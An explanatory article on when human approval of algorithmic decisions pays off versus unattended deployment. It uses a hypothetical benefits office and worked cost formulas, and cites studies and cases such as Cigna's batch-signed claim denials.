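# Human approval gates versus unattended deployment of algorithmic decisions

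## Case review, run sign-off and unattended deployment

Organisations that decide large numbers of similar cases often hand part of the work to an algorithm. This is a procedure, normally run as software, that scores people, ranks them or proposes a decision about each. Welfare agencies use algorithms to settle claims, employers to shortlist applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, hospitals to read scans, and insurers to price policies. The Swedish National Audit Office surveyed 13 government agencies for *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). In 2019 those agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies, and software made 121 million of them from start to finish, without any AI. Swedish agencies had been automating decisions since the 1970s, before the current interest in artificial intelligence.

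Any organisation that uses algorithms to make decisions has to settle who, if anyone, must approve an output before it takes effect. An *approval gate* is a point at which an algorithm's output cannot take effect until a person approves it. *Unattended deployment* lets outputs take effect without prior human approval, though people may audit them or hear appeals later.

### One application in a benefits office

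A hypothetical office pays a rent supplement to people whose income falls below a limit. A woman applies in March, having just left one part-time job and started another. The office collects her application form, the payroll records that employers file with the tax authority, and her earlier claims. A model, here a formula that a computer has fitted to thousands of past claims, turns these data into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means her income is more likely to exceed the limit. She scores 74. The office's threshold is 70, with refusal above it and payment below, so the proposed decision is a refusal. When the refusal takes effect, the office sends her a letter and she receives no money in April.

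The refusal is a mistake. Her old employer paid her final wages in the same month that her new employer first paid her, and the formula adds the two together as if she earned both every month. A *model driver* is an input that pushes the output up or down in a given case, and the main one here is the March payroll total. The office's software might show staff a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as plus 31 points for the March payroll total and minus 6 for a long record of accurate claims.

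The same steps from data to score to decision turn up well outside welfare. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe, converts the class into a risk score and bases the premium on it. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

### Where a person can stand

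Under *case review*, a person approves one decision about one applicant. An officer finds the final payslip in the woman's file and changes the proposed refusal to a payment. This is an *override*, a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's output. An officer who instead approves the refusal shows *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong output. A common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without giving due weight to evidence against it.

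Two rates describe how well the officers do. Suppose the software produces 1,000 proposed decisions, of which 50 are wrong. If the officers correct 30 of the 50, their *catch rate* is 60%. If they also change 19 of the 950 correct decisions into wrong ones, their *false-override rate* is 2%. The office then issues 39 wrong decisions instead of 50, but the officers have to read all 1,000 files.

That drawback is one reason to use *selective review*, which sends only some cases to a person, usually those where the model's confidence is lowest or the stakes are highest. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example similar to the woman's case: a welfare system should alert a staff member, and if necessary hand over the case, when income records conflict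 with declared income. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, so that a person approves each decision only above a certain value or where the applicant belongs to a vulnerable group.

Whether case review catches an error depends on the rule that picks the cases. If the office sends its officers every score within five points of the threshold, the woman's 74 reaches a person. An applicant with three overlapping employers and a score of 95 gets the same kind of wrong refusal, but nobody reviews it because the score is too far from the threshold. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases by themselves; many have no mechanism for doing so. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) surveys research that has not settled which cases should go to a person or who should review them.

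A *run sign-off* is a single approval that releases a whole batch of results or a new version of the model. At the benefits office, a manager might receive a summary of the month's 12,000 proposed decisions, with the share of refusals and a comparison with the month before, and release them all with one signature. The manager will not see the woman's refusal among them. Some runs are larger. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group, as the EDPS notes, had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, so the group could not hold up the release despite its doubts.

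In unattended deployment, a person gets involved only after a decision has taken effect. The letter goes out, and an officer first looks at the woman's case if she appeals. The office may also check an *audit sample*, a set of decisions it picks to review after they have taken effect. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO distinguishes "human involvement", which means a role in making the decision, from "human intervention", which means a review that somebody can request once an automated decision exists. The distinction matters legally because many duties depend on whether there was *meaningful human involvement*, the test for whether a person really took part in a decision. Different laws word this test differently.

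### Gates, advice and monitoring

People often call several of these arrangements "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and a switch if the process runs by default and the person can stop it, change it or reverse the result. An officer whose click is mandatory is a gate, however routine the click has become. A supervisor who watches a dashboard as refusals go out and can halt the mailing is a switch, even if the supervisor pays far more attention than the officer.

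A practical way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the responsible person is off sick. Claims pile up at a gate, whereas under monitoring the letters still go out. The question also helps classify run sign-off, which is easy to mislabel. Baum and Laux class batch review before release as monitoring with a delay, since the reviewer can still step in before anything takes effect. But if the batch cannot leave the office without the manager's signature, the signature is a gate by their own definition. If the batch leaves on the 28th unless the manager objects, the manager has only a veto.

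Advice also makes a person indispensable, but it is a separate arrangement because the person works out the decision instead of reviewing a proposed one, as at a gate. Baum and Laux take the example of a judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and must still decide on parole or on a sentence. The judge reasons from the law and the facts of the case, and the score is one piece of evidence. The equivalent at the benefits office would be an officer who works out the claim from the documents, with the number 74 noted in the file.

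In daily use, a tool meant to advise staff can come close to making the decision for them. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they often followed the tool. The EDPS sensibly concludes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should oversee it as if it were operating on its own.

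### Levels of automation and the monitoring job

The best-known source for the idea that automation comes in degrees is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people could control submersibles and their mechanical arms remotely while a computer handled parts of the task. It set out a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without regard to anyone. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for designers.

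Baum and Laux, using a version of the scale published in 2000, point to a break between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. This is a single step on the scale, like any other, but it moves the office from an approval gate to unattended deployment with a monitor.

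*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what such a monitor can accomplish in industrial plants and on flight decks. Researchers still cite this short paper in debates about human oversight. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine.

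People do that watching badly. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who only watch a process they used to run by hand also lose their skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills that operators had brought from manual work and that later staff would never acquire.

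There is also a logical difficulty in asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more precise criteria, the operator cannot follow its working in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She suggested that where a person must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if a more efficient method exists.

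This carries over partly to the benefits office. An officer with a file is better placed than an operator watching a dial, because the officer can read the payslip and the claim can wait an hour. But an officer who approves 200 correct proposals before meeting a wrong one has a job much like the operator's, even with an approval gate. The worry about skill also applies, because a recruit who has only ever approved proposals has had little practice in working out a claim.

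### The case for requiring approval

Supporters of a gate can first point out that a reviewer may have information the data lack. The woman's payslip shows a final payment, so an officer who reads it knows at once what the payroll total means. A better threshold would not have supplied that knowledge. The ICO notes that a pattern that holds for a large part of a population need not hold for the individual the decision is about. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, also argues that estimates of likelihood are not enough where ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences matter, as they do in the courts.

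Appeals can come too late to prevent harm. An appeal that restores a rent supplement in June cannot undo an eviction in May, and one fault in the data may affect thousands of people before the first appeal arrives. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers that oversight of a running system can matter most because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

A gate also makes someone answerable for the result. An officer who must approve a refusal has a reason to examine it and can be asked to defend it, provided the officer is free to withhold approval. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Client advisers were authorised to change the result, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, poor training and local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides.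 In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used matched income data to recover supposed welfare overpayments, staff formally responsible for checking debt notices processed many without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, calls this kind of approval ceremonial, as opposed to a substantive review of the evidence. These cases are evidence only against bad gates, but an organisation that adopts a gate to save money elsewhere is likely to build a bad one.

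### The case for unattended deployment

The first opposing argument is that delay also harms applicants. Most claims are straightforward, and each day a correct payment waits for a signature, someone goes without money they are entitled to. Review can also be inconsistent, because two officers may read the same payslip differently. The formula gives the same result for the same inputs, using criteria that, as the ICO notes, an organisation can audit and improve. Once the office discovers that its formula double-counts final wages, it can correct the fault for every later applicant, which is faster and more reliable than teaching 80 officers to avoid the same mistake.

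Reviewers also make mistakes. Barot concludes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some people accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle. If the software is more accurate than the officers on a given type of claim, an approval gate leaves the final decision to the less accurate of the two.

The Swedish National Audit Office examined large-scale automation in government, covering parental benefit, individual income tax and learner's permits for drivers. It found that automation had sped up decisions without raising administrative costs. Costs fell in all three areas, but the auditors could attribute the fall to automation only for parental benefit. Treatment became more equal in some respects, since every case passed through the same automatic checks. These systems applied programmed rules, so the findings are weaker evidence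 about a model like the imaginary office's, which estimates something about a person from past cases.

The auditors were much less satisfied with the agencies' checks. The agencies did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and their follow-up of fully automated decisions was too limited to give them a good enough way to find and correct wrong ones. The evidence for speed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for accuracy. The auditors told all three agencies to check whether their automated decisions were correct, but did not ask for officers to approve every case. They also advised the Transport Agency to consider automating more of its learner's permits.

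## When human review lowers the cost of errors

Whether an approval gate is worth having depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its mistakes reviewers catch, how many new mistakes they introduce, and how much their time costs.

### The net gain from one review

Take one proposed decision at the benefits office. With probability e, the model has got it wrong. An officer who reviews it notices and corrects the error with probability c, the catch rate, and each catch saves L, the loss that a wrong decision causes. The expected saving is therefore e·c·L. With probability 1 − e the proposal is correct, and the officer changes it into a wrong one with probability f, the false-override rate, at an expected cost of (1 − e)·f·L. The review itself costs k, which covers the officer's time and any harm the applicant suffers by waiting. The net gain from reviewing the case is

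e·c·L − (1 − e)·f·L − k

The formula assumes that every wrong decision does the same amount of harm, whether it is a false positive or a false negative, and that an error does no harm if it is caught. Neither assumption is true of a real office, but they make it easier to see which factors determine the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model errs in 2% of cases, and that officers catch 40% of its errors but wrongly change 0.5% of its correct proposals. Suppose also that a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £2. Catching errors saves 0.02 × 0.40 × £1,000 = £8.00 a case, while wrongly changing correct proposals costs 0.98 × 0.005 × £1,000 = £4.90. After paying £2.00 for the review, the office gains £1.10 a case, or £13,200 on a month's 12,000 decisions.

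Suppose a new version of the model halves the error rate to 1%. If nothing else changes, the saving from caught errors falls to £4.00 a case, and the cost of false overrides rises slightly to £4.95 because there are more correct proposals to override. Review now loses £2.95 a case. Even without wages it would lose £0.95, because the officers' false overrides cost more than the errors they catch would have.

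Setting the net gain to zero gives a break-even error rate of (f·L + k) ÷ ((c + f)·L), or about 1.73% with these figures. Even a false-override rate of half a percent matters a great deal here, because it applies to nearly every case, while the catch rate applies only to the few that are wrong.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a closely related condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If an extracted value has probability q of being correct, review lowers the expected loss only when q < 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that the value is still wrong after review. Lonkar's r combines errors the reviewer misses with correct values the reviewer wrongly changes. It is better to separate the two for a model that keeps improving, because missed errors become rarer over time and false overrides do not.

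### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Error rates can vary widely between cases even when the average is 2%. Suppose the software flags 10% of cases and these contain 60% of the errors. The error rate among flagged cases is then 12%. Reviewing a flagged case saves an average of £48.00 in caught errors and costs £4.40 in false overrides and £2.00 in time, a net gain of £41.60. Averaged over all the cases the office processes, reviewing only the flagged ones gains £4.16 per case, compared with £1.10 for reviewing every case. The remaining 90% of cases have an error rate of just under 0.9%, and the office loses about £3.40 on each one it reviews.

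Selective review still gains £1.73 per case processed when the model improves to a 1% error rate, if the errors are concentrated as before.

The systems in two recent papers did not find 60% of the errors in a tenth of the cases. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on software that labels how favourably a text treats a named person or organisation. In the least-confident tenth of predictions, the error rate was 42.2% on one collection of texts, against 13.2% overall, and 33.6% on another, against 7.6%. Those tenths held about 32% and 44% of the errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system whose flagged cases held 60% of the errors, but it had to flag 28% of cases. The table applies these concentrations to the benefits office, with its error rate at 2%.

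| Cases reviewed | Share of all errors among them | Net gain per case processed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | £1.10 |
| 10% (worked example) | 60% | £4.16 |
| 10% (sentiment, better concentration) | 44% | £2.86 |
| 10% (sentiment, worse concentration) | 32% | £1.89 |
| 28% (orthopaedic narratives) | 60% | £2.90 |

The real systems err much more than 2% of the time, so their concentrations may not hold at that rate. Still, even the weakest of them does better than reviewing everything.

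Some welfare agencies already use predicted risk to choose which cases to review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit that states administer. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefit bill, so states have a strong reason to check cases before paying benefits. In the simulation, agencies could rank cases by a statistical risk score, follow up discrepancies that a language model flags in the case file, or do both.

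With a risk score, a reviewer knows which file to open but not where in it to look for errors. Chohlas-Wood therefore assumed that reviewers would spend ten minutes on each part of the file and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. For a flag that points to a specific entry, the assumptions were five minutes and 80%. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% line, 26 fell below it with risk scores and flags combined, 25 with risk scores alone and 19 with flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

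Much of that advantage follows from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that a language model can flag 80% of the detectable errors in SNAP files, which nobody has yet shown. It also assumes that reviewers can miss errors but never introduce any, which sets f to zero and makes every form of review look better than it is.

### Chow's reject rule

The standard method for choosing which cases to flag comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, who worked out the best rule for a machine that may decline to classify an item. The procedure has four steps:

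1. Estimate the probability of each possible answer.
2. Take the most probable answer. If its probability is p, the chance of error is 1 − p.
3. Express the cost of rejecting the item as a fraction d of the cost of an error.
4. Accept the answer if 1 − p is below d. Otherwise reject the item, which in an office means passing it to a person.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two possible answers and d = 0.2. The machine answers when it gives either answer a probability above 80%, and otherwise rejects the case. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the machine only has to determine whether an answer's probability is above 80%.

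The cost of rejection has to include the reviewer's mistakes. If officers at the benefits office never made mistakes, d would be £2 ÷ £1,000, and they should review every proposal with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. With their actual catch and override rates, the threshold is the break-even rate of 1.73%, more than eight times as high, so an office that assumes its reviewers are perfect will send them far too many cases.

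Each extension of review also catches fewer errors per case than the one before. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of Chow's trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold. When the office lowers its threshold to a 5% chance of error, the last cases added to the queue each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so an officer reads about twenty of them to find one error.

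All this requires accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that they cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The second paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which at the benefits office would mean one for refusals and another for payments.

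### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends on the model's uncertainty but not on how well the reviewer handles a particular kind of case. An officer may be excellent at reading payslips but no better than the model at forecasting seasonal earnings. *Learning to defer* trains the model to account for that difference. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents an influential version of this method.

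The office starts with past cases for which it knows both the right answer and the officer's decision. It gives the model a third output, "defer", alongside "pay" and "refuse". Training penalizes the model for every wrong answer. If the model defers, it is penalized when the officer got that case wrong, and the office can add a penalty for the officer's time. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends the scheme to several reviewers by adding a separate "defer" output for each, with its own penalty.

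A count of mistakes changes in jumps, but the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore train on a substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it leads to the same rule as minimising mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their surrogate. The ideal rule is to defer to the officer when the officer is more likely than the model to be right on that kind of case.

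Suppose the model is 60% sure of each of two proposals. One depends on a payslip, which officers judge correctly 95% of the time, and the other on a forecast of seasonal earnings, which they judge correctly 55% of the time. Chow's rule treats the two alike because it uses only the model's confidence. A model trained to defer sends the payslip case to an officer and decides the forecast case itself.

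To get this gain, the office needs records of officers' decisions on a broad range of past cases, including many the model would now handle alone. The deferral rule also reflects the skills of the officers who made those decisions. If experienced staff leave, the model will keep deferring cases based on skills the office no longer has.

### Errors that the model makes confidently

The applicant with three overlapping employers has a score of 95. If the office's proposals with scores above 90 have been wrong only 1% of the time, that is below the break-even rate under Chow's rule, so nobody reviews this one. Yet the formula is almost certain to be wrong about this applicant, because it counts the same month's wages three times, and that same fault raises the score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) puts the value of reviewing a two-way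 decision at the smaller of p and 1 − p. That value is highest when the model gives both outcomes equal probability and close to zero when it gives one outcome nearly all the probability, whether or not that probability is justified.

Learning to defer has a better chance of catching these errors because its training data include the right answers. If officers corrected many past errors caused by overlapping jobs, the model can learn to pass such cases to them despite its high scores. But it can learn this only if its inputs distinguish those cases from others. If the office gives it monthly totals without the number of employers, an applicant with overlapping jobs looks the same as someone with one well-paid job. The model also cannot learn from a fault that appeared after training, such as a change in how employers file their payroll records.

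The same mechanism occurs in automated fact-checking. The system in *R2VC* (2026) looks up evidence for a claim and then judges whether the evidence supports it. Its most overconfident errors came from retrieval failures, mainly from fetching a page about the wrong person or thing. The system's judgement was reasonable given the page, so a confidence score that measures how well the claim fits the evidence will not reveal the error.

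The error rate at a given confidence level also varies with the type of question. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) examined answers that one model gave with at least 90% confidence. Of these, 3.9% were wrong on a set of biology questions and 38.1% were wrong on questions about the scientific literature, although the second figure is based on only 21 answers.

Flags cannot catch errors that leave no trace in the case file, such as an applicant's failure to disclose income from a job. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, flags alone could not bring Massachusetts under the 6% line because reviewers ran out of errors that the files could reveal. A risk score may still identify a household with undisclosed income as unusual, which is one reason the combined method did better. Otherwise the office depends on checks that ignore the model's confidence, such as an audit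 sample.

### How much review a target requires

Organisations often start from a target and ask how many cases a person has to see to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put 16 AI systems through 750 audits of patient records. One typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts below a threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

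a·s + (1 − a)·h

where a is the share of verdicts accepted without review, s is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Without review, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6% of cases to review, while GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2%, about a third more. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so clinicians spent their time on cases that needed it. An organisation that chose between the two by accuracy alone would miss this difference in review workload.

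Some systems could hardly use a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, and it met the requirement only when every case was reviewed. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with just 10.9% of cases sent to review, but the same threshold might not do as well on other cases. GLM-5.2 failed to qualify because Chatrath and colleagues required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to clear the target, and that was 72.5%.

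No clinicians reviewed the cases in this study, so h is an assumption that they would be right 90% of the time. This caps the accuracy of the whole arrangement at 90%, however good the AI system. It is also why every system needed review of more than 90% of cases by the time the target reached 85%, though part of that steep rise comes from a five-point safety margin, which raised the working target to 90%. If reviewers are less accurate than assumed, some arrangements fail much sooner than others. Sonnet 5's would still meet a 76% target with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time.

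*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers statistical guarantees that a system will meet a quality target. It assumes that the fallback, sending every task to a human expert, always meets the target. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the fallback fails for any target above 90%.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, set a different kind of target, for the accuracy of the automated answers alone. They used a small language model on questions that were nearly all about a supplied passage, and it answered 81% correctly. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict which answers were right. The table gives the share of answers left for people at each target. The unfamiliar questions came from six datasets not used to train the classifier, on which the model was right 65%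 of the time.

| Accuracy required of automated answers | Left for review, familiar questions | Left for review, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5% | 60.9% |
| 95% | 37.9% | 79.3% |
| 97% | 61.8% | 91.0% |

At the 95% target on familiar questions, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, against 19% overall, so the queue held most of the errors. When Alves and Vermeersch instead asked the model to state its own confidence, no threshold reached even 90%. A larger model would produce different percentages, so they are less useful than the finding that the need for review grows quickly when the questions change. That finding matters more because the figures for unfamiliar questions are a best case, since Alves and Vermeersch chose those thresholds when they could see the correct answers.

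### Losses that differ or cannot be undone

A tenant who is wrongly refused may lose the flat, whereas a wrongful payment costs the office money, some of which it may recover. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs £1,000 and a wrongful payment £250. Suppose also that the better model's error rate is 1% for both kinds of proposal and that officers perform as before. An officer who reviews a proposed refusal saves £1,000 by catching an error and loses only £250 by a false override, so each review gains about £0.76 on average. For a proposed payment, catching an error saves £250 and a false override loses £1,000, so each review loses £5.95 on average. A gate for refusals alone would therefore be worthwhile, even though a gate for all proposals was not.

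The office should also adjust the model's own threshold when the two errors have unequal costs. Under the rule in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), it should refuse an applicant only when the probability that they are over the limit exceeds the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the sum of the two costs. Here the threshold is £1,000 ÷ £1,250, or 80%. This adjustment costs almost nothing, so the office should judge a gate by how much it improves on a model whose threshold is already set properly.

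Technical analysis cannot settle the relative size of the losses. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a lower threshold for calling a defendant high-risk produces more false alarms, while a higher one misses more people who go on to reoffend. They regard the choice between these errors as a value judgment.

When each case has a monetary value, an organisation can use that value instead of an average. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) does this for payments, comparing automation with reviewing every case. Automation saves the cost of the reviews it avoids and the value of any fraud it blocks that a reviewer would have missed. It loses the value of any fraud it approves that a reviewer would have stopped, and some money from obstructing legitimate customers. A count of errors would not show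 that one missed transfer of £50,000 can outweigh the savings from thousands of avoided reviews.

Even a weighted average may be the wrong measure for irreversible harm, because good results on many minor matters can offset a disaster. Lonkar recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, which a system has to meet whatever its overall score. To show with 95% confidence that a system gets fewer than one critical item in a thousand wrong, an organisation has to check about 2,995 independent items and find no errors.

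Catching an error may also not prevent all of its harm. If an officer corrects a wrongful refusal but the money arrives after the rent was due, the correction may save only 80% of the loss. The saving in the original example then falls from £8.00 to £6.40, and reviewing every case loses 50p instead of gaining £1.10. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a more extreme version among AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. In 31% of 95 failed runs, something flagged a deviation but no response removed it. The sample excludes any runs that a repair rescued, so it cannot give a general rate of repair, but an organisation that counts flags as catches will overestimate c.

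### Waiting, workload and rare errors

The £2 for a review covers a few minutes of an officer's time. Suppose the queue also delays each applicant by three days, at a cost of £1 a day. The cost per review, k, then rises to £5, and reviewing every case at the 2% error rate loses £1.90 a case. The delay has little effect on selective review, which still gains £3.86 per case processed, because only a tenth of applicants wait.

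Delays grow faster than the workload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the standard queueing formula to the review of AI output. In this formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' capacity in use. That factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95% of the time. If an office fills its officers' last spare hours with extra checks, it may therefore delay every other applicant by far more than the time the checks take.

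Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that a sensible reviewer under such pressure takes a quick look at each draft, then examines it closely only if its apparent chance of error exceeds θ ÷ (κ·K). Here θ is the value of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everyone else in the queue, κ measures how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. As the queue lengthens, θ rises and so does the threshold. In their worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers pass more doubtful drafts without close examination just when such drafts become more common. They also spend less time on the drafts they do examine. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it shows that a queue can have this effect even when reviewers are neither lazy nor biased.

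So c depends partly on workload, and an office cannot rely on a value measured in a quiet month when it is busy. It probably depends on the error rate as well. Bainbridge's point about operators who watch for rare events suggests that officers will catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists enough time and regular exposure to faults among the conditions for effective review. If the officers' catch rate fell from 40% to 30% under the better model with a 1% error rate, the loss from reviewing every case would grow from £2.95 to £3.95.

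Selective review works against this decline, because 12% of the flagged cases officers see contain errors, which gives them more reason to stay alert. However, as Chatrath and colleagues note, the cases that a selective rule picks out may be systematically harder, which would lower the catch rate. Even so, in the worked example, reviewing only the flagged tenth saves more than it costs until the catch rate drops below about 5.3%, compared with 34.5% for reviewing every case at the 2% error rate.

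## What a reviewer can check in one case and in a whole run

The catch rate in these calculations depends on what an officer can find out while reviewing a single case. To find and correct a wrong decision, the officer needs enough time, evidence that did not come from the model, the competence to interpret it and the authority to change the result. An officer who lacks any of these can still click "approve", but doing so adds little to the decision's accuracy.

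### Time for one case

Suppose the benefits office expects each officer to approve 300 proposals in a seven-hour day. That leaves 84 seconds for each, including the time to open the file and record the result. A proper check, reading the application and comparing the payslips with the payroll records, might take six minutes. At that rate an officer can check 70 cases a day, less than a quarter of the 300. Checking all 12,000 of the month's proposals would take 1,200 hours, or about 171 working days for one officer.

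An officer with 300 files has to ration the time. One way is to glance at every file for 30 seconds, which takes two and a half hours, and spend the other four and a half hours on 45 full checks. Bartolucci and Vivo's ideal reviewer does much the same. This works only if the officer can spot the doubtful files at a glance. A glance might reveal a missing document or an implausible date of birth, but probably not the fault in the woman's claim, because a payroll total that counts two jobs at once looks like any other.

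Average review time is therefore a useful but limited measure. An officer who averages 84 seconds may have spent ten minutes on some files and a few seconds on the rest, and that may be a sensible way to work. But with that average, no more than 23% of the files can have had a six-minute check.

### Evidence, competence and authority

More time would not help an officer who sees only the score of 74, the threshold and the March payroll total, which caused the formula's error. The officer needs evidence that could contradict the proposal, such as the final payslip or a phone call to the former employer. A feature attribution can help the officer decide where to look. But if it gives the payroll total 31 points, it shows only how the model used that figure, not whether the figure is correct.

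The officer also has to understand the payslip, including whether it shows a final payment and which income counts under the rules. Ideally, the officer would also know which mistakes the software tends to make. The EDPS notes that people who feel unqualified to judge complex or specialised data may defer to the system's apparent expertise.

According to the EDPS, operators with formal authority to override a system may still hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system's recommendation later turns out to be right. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. If an approval takes one click and an override takes 15 minutes of written justification, each override takes as long as reviewing almost 11 other files at 84 seconds each.

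### Cigna's batches of denials

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, approved claim denials far faster than anyone could check them. Patrick Rucker and colleagues described the arrangement in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each.

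Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares incoming claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure does not match the diagnosis, the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. This is sign-off on a whole run, although many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

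Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the number of denials also limits the average time a doctor could have spent on each. A company scorecard listed 121,000 denials for one medical director in January and February 2022. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 seven-hour days, each denial would have taken just over eight seconds on average. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecard counted total denials. The company did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

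Speed made the denials worthwhile for Cigna. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

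One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, although the result had confirmed a deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood sample, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. The second doctor's mistake came more from faulty reasoning than from speed, since few patients could show an earlier deficiency before their first test for one. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals probably corrected only a small share of the wrong denials.

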